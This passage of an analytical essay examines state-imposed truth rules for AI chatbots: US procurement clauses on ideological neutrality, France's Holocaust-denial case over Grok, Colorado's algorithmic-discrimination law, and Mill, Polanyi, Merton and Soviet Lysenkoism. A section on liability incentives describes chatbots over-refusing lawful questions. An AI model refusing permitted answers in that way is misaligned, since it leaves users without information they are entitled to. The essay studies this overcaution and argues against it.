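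The department also left out its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories. It says the policy is complex to apply to basic and applied research, including deciding which AI models it should cover, and promises further guidance. For now, the exclusion keeps the clause from applying to many of the researchers whose work it might have affected, though it is not an admission that the principles would harm science.

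### The GSA clause, from draft to contract

The clause with the widest reach comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that agencies across the government use. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and was in some ways stricter than the executive order. It named DEI as a dogma and banned intentional ideological judgments, but left out the exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily discover. The draft let GSA run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" without having to show the vendor the questions. It also prohibited systems from refusing government requests because of a company's discretionary policies.

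The law firm Baker Botts quickly warned that the draft offered no standard for distinguishing ideological content from legitimate safety measures. GSA might treat companies' tests for demographic bias, which some state laws increasingly require, as ideological.

GSA published a revised draft in June as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and asked for comments by 3 August. The new draft dropped the reference to DEI and the ban on refusals. But Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) identifies the bias provisions as the one area where the June draft was stricter. It required vendors to ensure that the model followed the principles, instead of only making "commercial efforts" to follow them. It also listed ways ideology might enter a model, including the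 choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

In return, vendors got better protection against arbitrary decisions. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that GSA would have to give written notice of a violation, disclose enough for the vendor to understand the finding, and allow time to fix the problem before it could end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

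GSA received more than 75 comments on the rule. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and runs other companies' models on its platform, asked GSA to withdraw it. The company argued that it is irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's "probabilistic AI system" does (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). A model's output depends partly on chance, so the same question can produce a balanced answer one time and a lopsided one the next. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (CGP, 2026) added that most contractors only use or integrate models built by others, so they generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality.

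Both objections are strong against a duty to "ensure" neutrality, since no test can cover every answer a model might give, but weaker against a duty to look for patterns and correct them. A factory cannot promise that every bolt is perfect, but its customers can set a tolerance and inspect samples. The executive order allows this approach because it targets judgments that developers encode intentionally and requires OMB to account for technical limitations.

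GSA conceded much to its critics in the final version, which it released at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. The policy still requires "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions with accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.

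| | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both principles | Ensure both principles | "Reasonable efforts" at factual accuracy |
| Ban on ideological manipulation | Yes, naming DEI | Yes, without naming DEI | Mostly dropped |
| Government testing | At any time, with undisclosed questions | At any time, with disclosure if GSA acts on the result | Still allowed, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
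| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Reasonable costs, capped by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

The final clause applies to AI the government buys, not to tools that contractors use only internally. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of commercial contracts on 6 November.

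Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah". She said the changes reflect how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement is (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). GSA could not remove the requirement altogether because the executive order still binds the agency. The clause no longer lists the "unbiased AI principles", but vendors must still supply documents and testing methods related to them on request.

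The remaining dispute is mostly about the phrase "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but told Will she doesn't know exactly what the phrase means. She worries that officials could use it to reject vendors by labeling content they dislike as ideological.

The word "unsolicited" helps by limiting the test to material the user didn't ask for. If an official requests crop figures and gets a lecture on colonialism, or on the evils of big government, the agency has a fair complaint. Other cases are much less clear. Suppose a health official asks why more Black women than white women die in childbirth, and the model lists discrimination among the possible causes. Reviewers would disagree about whether that is a relevant research finding or ideology that nobody requested.

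GSA therefore reduced what vendors must promise but kept much of its power to act against them. It can suspend a model even if the vendor has made every reasonable effort at accuracy. Federal agencies can already end most contracts for their own convenience, so this power adds less than it might seem. Still, vendors who don't know what the tests contain have a reason to avoid anything that might look ideological, including accurate statements on disputed subjects. The tests also cover truthfulness, so a model could in principle fail for being evasive. China's standard mostly lacks this safeguard, and its strength in the United States depends on how GSA weighs leaving out a fact against stating an unwelcome one.

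Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, called the result a better balance that offers less opportunity for "political weaponization". He also told Will that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret the accuracy requirement broadly and pressure a vendor.

### The Pentagon memo and the record of enforcement

The Pentagon kept the principles that GSA had largely dropped from its clause. On 20 October 2026, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told purchasing officials in a memo that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the memo's three templates. One helps officials choose which disclosures to require, another lists the documents for bidders to submit, and the third provides contract wording. Tenaglia lets each part of the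 department adapt the language to the risk and purpose of a purchase.

A company that sells the same model to several agencies may face a different rule at each. The Energy Department asks for equal treatment of viewpoints, GSA for reasonable efforts at accuracy, and the Pentagon for documents that show compliance with both original principles. Defenders can call this the flexibility the executive order called for, but the differences also give a cautious company a reason to build for the strictest of the three rules.

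Another order, signed on 29 September 2026, does not seem to have changed any of this. It makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also presents the term as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". The 2025 order applies to "LLMs", which it defines separately. Tenaglia was still relying on that order three weeks after the term changed.

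As of early December 2026, no agency is publicly known to have refused or ended a contract because a model broke the Unbiased AI Principles. In the nearest case, which had a different cause, GSA removed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from its contract programs after the administration designated the company a supply-chain risk. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) connects the designation to a dispute over whether the government could use the company's AI for any lawful purpose. The removal is evidence that the government will exclude a major developer, but not that it will do so over a chatbot's political answers.

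No cases are known, possibly because vendors already comply, agencies have not tested much, or companies adjusted their models quietly before anyone complained. The GSA clause is also too recent to have produced many disputes.

### Pressure on the public's chatbots

The purchasing argument assumes that the government's terms affect only the government's copy of a model. A developer can easily ensure this by complying through a separate system prompt for federal customers, and M-26-04 lists customisable instructions among the controls that agencies may ask about. But the final GSA clause covers how a vendor designs and trains its model as well as how it configures it. If a company sells one model to everybody, any changes it makes in training would also reach the public, which is the risk Ball and Hackemann warn of.

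Defenders can answer that nobody forces a company to change the public version of its model, and that the public gains if the change makes the model more accurate. This is a good answer for corrections like the one Google made to its historical pictures, but a weaker one when a company drops accurate material on a disputed subject to avoid trouble with one customer. It is plausible that the public version loses material this way, but the contract terms alone don't prove that it has happened.

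Officials can also pressure companies over their public chatbots without buying anything. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots that had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He called such answers misleading, demanded internal records on how the companies shape their chatbots' output, and said they might have broken the state's consumer protection law.

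A ranking of presidents is a judgement with no correct order to check it against, which weakens the defence that Bailey was only asking whether companies that advertise objective products deliver them. His letters also lacked the limits that make the federal rules defensible, since they concerned the products everyone uses and made no exception for opinions that a user had requested. A company might try to avoid another letter by having its chatbot decline to rank presidents, but Microsoft received a letter even though its Copilot had reportedly declined.

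## The cases for banning only specific falsehoods and for no official line

People who would ban only specific falsehoods base their case on the difference between claims that evidence can settle and judgments that it can't. Historians can check a chatbot's account of Auschwitz against the camp's records, its ruins and the testimony of survivors and guards, but they can't check its ranking of presidents that way. Supporters of these narrow bans would let the state forbid a claim if the evidence has settled the matter, the claim does specific harm, and independent courts decide what breaks the law. They argue that such a ban can protect knowledge, because a confident false answer leaves someone who trusts it less informed than if they had never asked.

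### Holocaust denial and the French case against Grok

In November 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi. Grok's reply, quoted in The Jewish Chronicle (2025), described the crematoria at Auschwitz as facilities for disinfecting against typhus with Zyklon B, the pesticide that the SS used to murder people there. The Auschwitz Memorial objected publicly, and *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* (Adamson, 2025) reports that Grok's answers on the subject appeared accurate by 21 November. By then several ministers had reported Grok's posts to the Paris prosecutor as "manifestly illicit", two rights groups had filed a criminal complaint, and prosecutors had added the matter to an existing investigation of X.

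France has punished Holocaust denial since 1990 under the Gayssot Act, with up to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. The act covers only crimes against humanity, as defined in the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, that a court has tied to a convicted person or a criminal organisation. In 2012 France's Constitutional Council struck down a law against denying genocides that parliament had recognised, which in practice meant the Armenian genocide. In 2016 it upheld the Gayssot Act, partly because courts had established the Nazi crimes. Unlike a parliamentary majority, a court has to hear evidence and give reasons for its findings.

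A ban this narrow leaves historians largely free to revise accepted figures. In 1945 Soviet investigators announced that four million people had died at Auschwitz. Franciszek Piper, a historian at the camp's museum, later reduced the figure to about 1.1 million, which historians now generally accept. France's highest criminal court held in 1997 that disputing the number of victims at a particular camp is not in itself an offence, though grossly understating it in bad faith is. Piper's correction would therefore have been legal in France. A rule that made chatbots repeat the official figure would have protected the error for decades.

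Many French historians still dislike the law. In 2005 nineteen historians and writers called for the repeal of the Gayssot Act and three later laws about the past. One of them, Pierre Vidal-Naquet, had spent years refuting Holocaust deniers. The newest of the four laws required schools to recognise the "positive role" of France's presence overseas, especially in North Africa. That provision, which the government withdrew a year later, mandated a favourable interpretation of colonial rule rather than banning a falsehood. The Gayssot Act may not have caused the newest law, but it had made legislating about history more normal.

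The Grok case has moved slowly. Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026 and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to interviews on 20 April, which neither attended. Days earlier, the US Justice Department had refused to help. In a letter reported by the Wall Street Journal and cited by Reuters, the department accused France of using criminal law to regulate "a public square" in a way contrary to the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The Paris prosecutors said they knew of no such letter and stressed their judicial independence, according to CP24 (2026).

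In May the chief prosecutor, Beccuau (2026), handed the case to investigating judges. She listed nine suspected offences, most of them about child abuse images, sexual deepfakes, personal data and the workings of the platform. The last is denial of crimes against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok. She asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which precedes any trial. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that X denies wrongdoing and that Musk called the February search a "political attack". At the end of August Johanna Brousse, one of the prosecutors, was still calling for Musk to face formal investigation, in a book about her work described in *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026). No court had yet ruled on whether Grok's post was a crime.

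If the case reaches trial, judges will have to decide whether a company denies a crime when its model generates a sentence that no employee wrote or approved. The word "facilitated" leaves this open. The judges could punish a company only if it knew about such answers and did nothing, which would be a modest extension of the existing law. Making a company liable for every answer would be much harsher, since nobody can test every possible conversation.

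French officials also alerted their digital regulator to possible breaches of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The DSA treats as illegal whatever EU or national law already forbids, and has no list of false statements of its own. Holocaust denial is therefore illegal content in France under the DSA because the Gayssot Act bans it. A service that stores users' posts is not liable for illegal material if it did not know about it or removed it promptly on finding out. But this protection is for material that users supply, so it fits badly when the platform's own chatbot wrote the post. It fits a private conversation with a separate chatbot even worse, because outsiders cannot see the answer to report it.

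The DSA also requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess and reduce "systemic risks". One is the spread of illegal content, a category as precise as the laws that define it. Another is harm to "civic discourse", a vague term, and a company could reduce that risk by having its chatbot avoid politics. Someone who favours narrow bans can accept the duty about illegal content and reject the one about civic discourse.

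### Anti-discrimination laws and "truthful outputs"

The Trump administration accuses some American states of ordering models to produce falsehoods. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Trump wrote that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He had the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides such laws. The administration's theory is that a company deceives its customers if it alters a model's truthful answers to comply with state law.

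Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as who gets a mortgage, a job or a place at university. Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, raising six constitutional claims and arguing that developing a model is a form of expression, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the suit, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

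The Justice Department (2026) objected on equal-treatment grounds that Colorado required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in outcome between races or sexes, and that it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. Brett Shumate, who heads the department's Civil Division, also said that such laws "force AI models to produce false results".

He would be right in the following case. Suppose 10% of one group of loan applicants and 20% of another will default, and a bank's model identifies all of them without error. The bank will reject twice as large a share of the second group. If the law required equal rejection rates, the model would have to falsely label some reliable borrowers as risky or some future defaulters as safe.

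Colorado's law, though, defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so it did not require equal rates. American discrimination law often lets a lender or employer keep a practice with unequal effects if the practice serves a real business need and no fairer alternative would meet it, so the bank with the perfect model would have a good defence.

An unequal outcome can be the first sign that a model is making a mistake. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting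 the error would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A duty to look for unequal effects would have made this model more accurate.

Defenders of the state laws cite cases like this and point out that civil rights law already covers the same decisions when people make them. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the states' right to protect their residents, points to 40 attorneys general from both parties, including Colorado's Phil Weiser, who opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. But the court had not considered the charge about false results when Colorado changed course. Three days after the Justice Department intervened, a judge suspended enforcement with Weiser's agreement because legislators were already rewriting the law.

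The new version of Colorado's law, signed on 14 May 2026, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). From January 2027 it will instead require transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when automated tools materially influence an important decision. One of the legislators involved called the result a bill "that nobody's happy with, but everyone can live with" (ArcaMax). xAI's suit was still pending after the change, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), though EPIC expects that some or all of the suit's claims may no longer matter. LexBlog attributes the substance of the rewrite mainly to business pressure and the governor's working group, and credits the federal challenge with speeding up the old law's end. This suggests that the retreat was not an admission that the old law produced falsehoods.

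The old law mostly governed decisions about individuals rather than claims about the world, so little of it was a content mandate. The exception was a small provision that exempted chatbots that only answered questions from the "high-risk" rules if their terms of use prohibited "discriminatory or harmful" content. A cautious company might have applied that prohibition to accurate answers, such as one about crime rates by ethnic group. The federal charge fits this provision better than it fits its main target, the rules on lending and hiring.

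### Mill, Polanyi and Merton on official truth

Opponents of any official line believe that a society finds and corrects its mistakes through open criticism, and that a state damages the process that made a claim trustworthy when it exempts that claim from criticism. Their objection therefore applies even to a well-written rule.

The classic argument is in *On Liberty* (1859) by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. If a suppressed opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct an error, and whoever suppressed it has assumed they cannot be wrong. Mill accepts that people have to act on their best beliefs, but he thinks they may rely on a belief only if everyone has been free to attack it, because the only safeguard for even the best-supported beliefs is "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". His example is Newton's physics, which people could not trust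 as fully if nobody were allowed to question it. Einstein later showed that Newton's theory was only approximately right.

More often, Mill thinks, the suppressed opinion is partly true and supplies something the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, he thinks people need to hear it, or they will hold the truth as a "dead dogma" and forget the reasons for it. For example, the SS used Zyklon B at Auschwitz to kill lice in clothing as well as to kill people, and deniers exploit the first fact to hide the second. A student who knows both facts can explain what is wrong with Grok's answer, while one whose chatbot avoids the whole subject may not know how to respond when a denier brings up the lice.

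Mill does allow punishment for harm. He says a newspaper may write that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who tells this to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. The speaker is punishable because of the crowd, whether or not the accusation is true. On this reasoning, a state could stop a chatbot from helping to organise an attack on a synagogue, but a general ban on denial would be much harder to justify.

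However, Mill's argument depends on debate. He insists that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and defend them in earnest. A chatbot normally gives one answer, in private, with no opponent present. The Grok post was public, so the Auschwitz Memorial could see it and object, and Grok's answers improved within days. If Grok had given the same answer to a teenager in a private chat, the Memorial would never have known. Leaving chatbots alone therefore does not produce the contest of opinions that Mill was defending.

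This weakens the case for inaction more than it strengthens the case for an official answer. If one provider's false answer is hard to correct, a false answer that every provider must give is harder still. Mill proposed a better approach when he discussed state examinations. On religion, politics and other disputed subjects, he wrote, examiners should test whether students know who holds an opinion and on what grounds, rather than ask whether it is true. A chatbot could likewise report the main positions and the evidence for each. This would work well for the ethics of abortion but badly for the facts of Auschwitz, where presenting two positions would suggest that historians disagree when they do not.

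Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, explains in *The Republic of Science* (1962) why no authority can replace this process in research. He imagines a group of people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. If each took a share of the pieces and worked alone, few of the pieces would fit together. They do far better working in sight of one another, because whenever one person fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. If they all had to wait for a director's orders, the group would be little faster than the director alone. Scientists coordinate in the same way, by adjusting to one another's published results. Polanyi concludes that an authority can "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but cannot shape it.

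A content mandate can do this kind of harm without giving any scientist orders. If researchers increasingly learn about one another's work through chatbots, a rule that makes chatbots hide or distort some results keeps researchers from seeing part of what others have found. How much this matters depends on how many of them rely on chatbots without reading the papers.

Polanyi defends the right of journals to reject work that seems implausible, and accepts that they will sometimes reject a good idea, so he gives no support to treating every claim equally. He cares about where the authority to judge comes from. Each scientist can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements extend across the whole of science with nobody at the top. A chatbot that follows the scientific consensus on vaccines therefore does what Polanyi would want. A law requiring chatbots to follow the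 consensus is less harmless than it looks, because officials would have to write down what the consensus is, and their document would be out of date whenever scientists changed their minds, until someone revised it.

The American sociologist Robert Merton's essay *Science and Technology in a Democratic Order* (1942) lists "organised scepticism" among the rules that scientists expect one another to follow. It means withholding judgement until the facts are in and then examining every claim by logic and evidence. Merton calls it organised because it does not depend on scientists being unusually open-minded. Referees, rivals and attempts to repeat an experiment test a claim even when its author is stubborn. He expected this habit to cause trouble with states and churches, because scientists ask factual questions about matters that other institutions want people to respect.

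Scientists often fall short of Merton's norms. Ian Mitroff (1974) interviewed scientists who studied the Moon rocks from the Apollo missions and found that many were deeply committed to their own theories, and that some considered this commitment useful. Merton's argument still holds if rival scientists are equally committed and free to publish, but not if the state protects one side from its rivals, as the Soviet state did in genetics.

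Merton's argument is harder to apply to chatbots than to scientific papers. A paper has an author, a date and a fixed text that others can criticise. A chatbot's answer may change with the wording of the question or an edit to the system prompt, and usually only one person reads it. A government could make chatbots easier to criticise by requiring developers to publish the chatbots' instructions, keep old versions available and let outsiders test them. These requirements would not involve officials deciding which answers are correct.

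### Why companies block more than the law asks

Even if courts can be trusted to define a falsehood, companies may respond to a ban by blocking too much. Jack Balkin, in *Free Speech and Hostile Environments* (1999), calls this "collateral censorship", which happens when the state holds one private party liable for another's speech. Liu and colleagues found the same incentive in rules for AI.

Suppose a company earns one cent from an answer and faces a fine of €45,000 if the answer turns out to be illegal. Answering loses money on average if the chance of a fine is greater than one in 4.5 million. The user might value a correct answer at far more than a cent, but the company still earns only a cent, so it will refuse many questions that almost certainly have lawful answers. For example, it might block a careful explanation of Zyklon B along with claims that the gas chambers never existed.

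Courts have accepted this reasoning. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a bookseller under a rule that punished him for stocking an obscene book even if he did not know what was in it. The court reasoned that booksellers under such a rule would stock only books they had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books too. France's Constitutional Council reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove plainly illegal posts after a complaint, with fines of up to €250,000. It found that the law would encourage platforms to remove whatever people complained about, legal or not.

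Lausson (2026) reports in *Un amendement au Sénat obligerait TikTok, Instagram et X à retirer en* that on 26 October 2026 the French government proposed requiring platforms to remove calls to insurrection within one hour or face blocking. The proposal would penalise platforms for removing too little, and would give them little time to decide whether an angry post is a call to insurrection or a joke.

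Balkin was writing about other people's speech, while a chatbot's answer is the company's own product. This makes liability fairer, because the company chose the training and can change it, but it may also make overblocking worse. The author of a deleted post can complain and may care enough to go to court. When a chatbot withholds an answer, there is no author to object, and the user may never learn that a better answer was possible.

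Commercial pressure discourages refusals, since customers leave a chatbot that refuses too much. This pressure is probably strong for cooking and computer code, and weak for the history of genocide, which few people pay to ask about. Governments can also limit excessive refusals by punishing only companies that knew of a specific illegal answer and failed to act. China's ceiling on refusals limits them too, but pushes models towards the official account. A narrow ban with a knowledge requirement is better than the alternatives at avoiding both excessive refusals and pressure towards an official account, though it will let some false answers through.

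### The power of a few companies

The most common objection to having no official line is that if the state leaves chatbots alone, a handful of companies will decide what hundreds of millions of people hear about politics and history, and voters cannot remove those companies' executives. Musk's public promise to "fix" Grok illustrates the concern. Mill's work does not straightforwardly rebut this objection, since he feared the tyranny of social opinion as much as that of governments.

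Still, errors are easier to find when they come from one company than when they come from a government mandate. When Gemini produced its false historical pictures, users could compare them with the output of other companies' products, and critics could ridicule Google without fear of prosecution. A mandate imposes the same requirement on every provider it covers, which removes the comparison that would expose a mistake. A government also has a stake in many of the questions people ask, such as whether its economic policy worked or its police broke the law. Companies have interests too, but few have a stake in as many subjects.

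This answer depends on the quality of the competition. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can share its errors. Waight and colleagues, for example, found that several American models described China's government more favourably in Chinese. People who do not know that an answer is false have no reason to try another chatbot, and many will use whichever one came with their phone. Opponents of an official line therefore need a policy on company power, and the most suitable measures are disclosure, access for independent testers, open-weight models and ordinary competition law. Officials can abuse these too, for instance by threatening to block a merger because they dislike a chatbot's answers, but such abuse is easier to recognise than bias in an official definition of truth.

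The US Supreme Court considered the objection about company power in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws that limited how social networks could remove or demote posts. The states argued that the networks were suppressing conservative views. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a government may not alter private speech to achieve its own idea of a better balance. But the case concerned feeds that companies had arranged by their own written standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the same protection applies when a company leaves the judgement to an AI system. The court has not answered that question, so it remains unsettled in American law whether a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech.

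## What enforced doctrine did to Soviet genetics

Polanyi and Merton both expected science to suffer where a state settles scientific questions by authority, as the Soviet Union did in biology. From 1948 to 1964 the Communist Party made the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity official doctrine and suppressed the genetics that universities taught in most other countries. Historians have known the outline since the 1960s, and Soviet archives that opened around 1990 have let them reconstruct many of the decisions.

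### Mendel's peas and Lysenko's wheat

Genetics began with Gregor Mendel, a 19th-century friar who bred peas. When he crossed pure tall plants with pure short ones, all the offspring were tall. When those offspring fertilised themselves, about a quarter of the next generation were short. Mendel proposed that each plant carries two copies of a hereditary factor and passes on one of them at random. A plant is short only if it receives the short version twice, which happens 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the time.

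In the early 20th century the American biologist Thomas Morgan and his students located these factors, now called genes, on the chromosomes in the cell nucleus. A plant normally passes on its genes unchanged, regardless of the weather it grew in. Genes sometimes mutate, but the mutations aren't directed toward what a farmer wants. So breeders have to cross plants, grow many offspring and select the best, which takes years.

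Lysenko, who came from a Ukrainian peasant family, began by studying how temperature affects the way crops grow. Winter wheat needs weeks of cold before it will form ears, so farmers sow it in autumn and lose much of it in a hard winter. Lysenko promoted "vernalization", moistening and chilling the seed so that farmers could sow it in spring. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) points out that American, Russian and German researchers had already studied the effect without finding that it raised yields. Still, Roll-Hansen (2013) considers Lysenko's early work a small but genuine contribution to plant physiology. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, valued vernalization because it could make different varieties flower at the same time, which would let him cross them.

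Lysenko later claimed that such treatment changed the plant's heredity, so that winter wheat could permanently become spring wheat. This was a version of the old idea that acquired characteristics are inherited. He and the philosopher Isaak Prezent expanded it into a general theory that denied the existence of genes. Lysenko named the theory after Ivan Michurin, a celebrated fruit breeder who died in 1935 and whose main ideas, according to Borinskaya and colleagues, had nothing in common with Lysenko's.

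A researcher could settle the disagreement by sowing grain from the treated plants in spring without chilling it. The new plants would form ears if Lysenko was right and mostly stay leafy if the geneticists were right. But Lysenko rejected the statistics that such tests require. In 1939 his student Ermolaeva reported that the proportions in her families of peas varied too much for Mendel's law to be true. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov replied in 1940 that the law predicts this much variation. In a family of n plants, the expected number with the more common trait is 3n/4, and the standard deviation, a measure of the usual scatter, is √(n × 3/4 × 1/4). A family of 20 should therefore have 15 such plants, give or take about two, so a family with 12 is no evidence against Mendel. Lysenko dismissed the calculation as irrelevant to biology.

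### Promotion before proof

Soviet officials wanted Lysenko to be right because they were short of food. In the late 1920s Stalin began forcing peasants into collective farms, agriculture fell into crisis, and the government demanded quick results from scientists. In 1929 four specialists wrote in an agricultural newspaper that vernalization was promising but needed thorough testing before wide use. The authorities ordered its immediate use in 1931. Lysenko also promised new crop varieties in two to three years, instead of the four to five that geneticists were promising.

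Lysenko's fame grew faster than the evidence for his claims. Many accounts credit the Soviet press with making him famous, but Lukas Joos argues that newspapers were repeating the views of officials at Ukraine's agriculture ministry, who had their own reasons for favouring him (in *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, edited by deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017).

Much of that evidence came from questionnaires that collective farms filled in. A farm chairman who reported that an official technique had failed could look like a saboteur, so the answers were probably too favourable. Still, by 1935 it was clear that vernalization took a lot of labour and could reduce germination. Lysenko blamed the failures on enemies, which appealed to Stalin, who was already turning to terror.

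The famine of 1932–33, in which about six million people died, came mainly from collectivisation and the state's seizure of grain, and poor harvests made it worse. Popular accounts sometimes blame Lysenko, but at the time he only headed a laboratory in Odessa. The famine helped his career, though. After it, the Soviet agriculture commissar told Vavilov to give Lysenko's work full assistance, and Vavilov complied.

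Lysenko then gained control of appointments. Vavilov had been running a research network that *Human genetics in troubled times and places* puts at 400 stations and about 20,000 workers. The government removed him as president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences in 1935. The state shot his successor, Alexander Muralov, during Stalin's Great Purge, and Lysenko became president in 1938. He gave his allies important posts, and his theory began to appear in school and university textbooks.

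Geneticists could still argue back, and they debated Lysenko at the academy in 1936 and again in Moscow in 1939, where party philosophers acted as judges. The judges rebuked Lysenko for using his administrative powers against opponents, but endorsed his criticism that genetics was impractical. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, the 1936 debate contributed to the Party leadership's decision to postpone an international genetics congress due to meet in Moscow in 1937. The congress met in Edinburgh instead.

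In June 1939 Lysenko and Prezent complained to the head of the government, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. Borinskaya and colleagues write that this complaint prompted Vavilov's arrest in 1940. He died of starvation in prison in early 1943. Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics, and a former student who had changed sides took over Vavilov's plant institute and dismissed almost all his followers. By the end of 1940 Lysenko's circle controlled nearly every major centre of genetics in the two academies, although universities taught the subject for another eight years. Arrests and appointments therefore did much of the damage before any doctrine was compulsory.

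### The August 1948 session

After the Second World War, geneticists tried to recover their position with support from British and American colleagues. The Cold War soon made those contacts look disloyal. Another famine had killed about two million people, and Lysenko again offered a remedy. Stalin had given him 200 grams of a branching wheat in late 1946, and Lysenko promised yields of 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the usual 700 to 800.

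In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who ran the Party's science section, gave a lecture criticising Lysenko for suppressing other approaches. Kojevnikov (1998), in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*, recounts that Lysenko listened secretly, complained to Stalin and offered to resign as president. Stalin took his side. Kojevnikov argues that Lysenko almost lost this dispute and that the outcome of such disputes was not fixed in advance. Borinskaya and colleagues think he was certain to win. Their better evidence is a letter of October 1947 in which Stalin told Lysenko that Michurin's was the only scientific view of heredity. But if even the Party's science official did not know that the question was closed, other people could not have known either.

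The academy met from 31 July to 7 August 1948 to hear Lysenko's report on biology, which Stalin had edited himself. The historian Kirill Rossianov, who studied the marked draft, found that Stalin had cut much of its talk of "bourgeois" science and had written a mocking question about mathematics beside Lysenko's claim that all science depends on class. Medvedev (2003) writes in *Stalin och Lysenko* that Lysenko came to the Kremlin for Stalin's approval late on 27 July, four days before the session.

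The organisers prepared so quickly that most opponents outside the academy did not know about the meeting. The geneticist Iosif Rapoport heard of it by chance and had trouble getting into the building. About 700 people attended, and only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing remarks, Lysenko announced that "the Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it" (*Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science*, 1948).

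Kojevnikov compares the session to a Party congress, where members could argue before a vote but not afterwards. Three of the eight defenders recanted at once and four more did later. The eighth, Rapoport, never recanted. The Party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively opposed Michurin's followers and failed to teach their doctrine. Officials withdrew and destroyed several biology textbooks, along with mutant strains and other genetic material. A laboratory may need years to replace a breeding stock, and until it does, it cannot repeat experiments that depend on that stock.

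### How large the losses were

Most of the usable numbers are in the account by Borinskaya and colleagues. They vary a good deal in quality.

| Loss | Figure | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the agricultural academy shot, 1936–38 | 12 of 52 | Precise, but the purge also killed people for reasons unrelated to genetics |
| Vavilov's plant institute | At least 10 leading researchers dead, 12 in prison or exile for years, more than 26 dismissed | Incomplete list |
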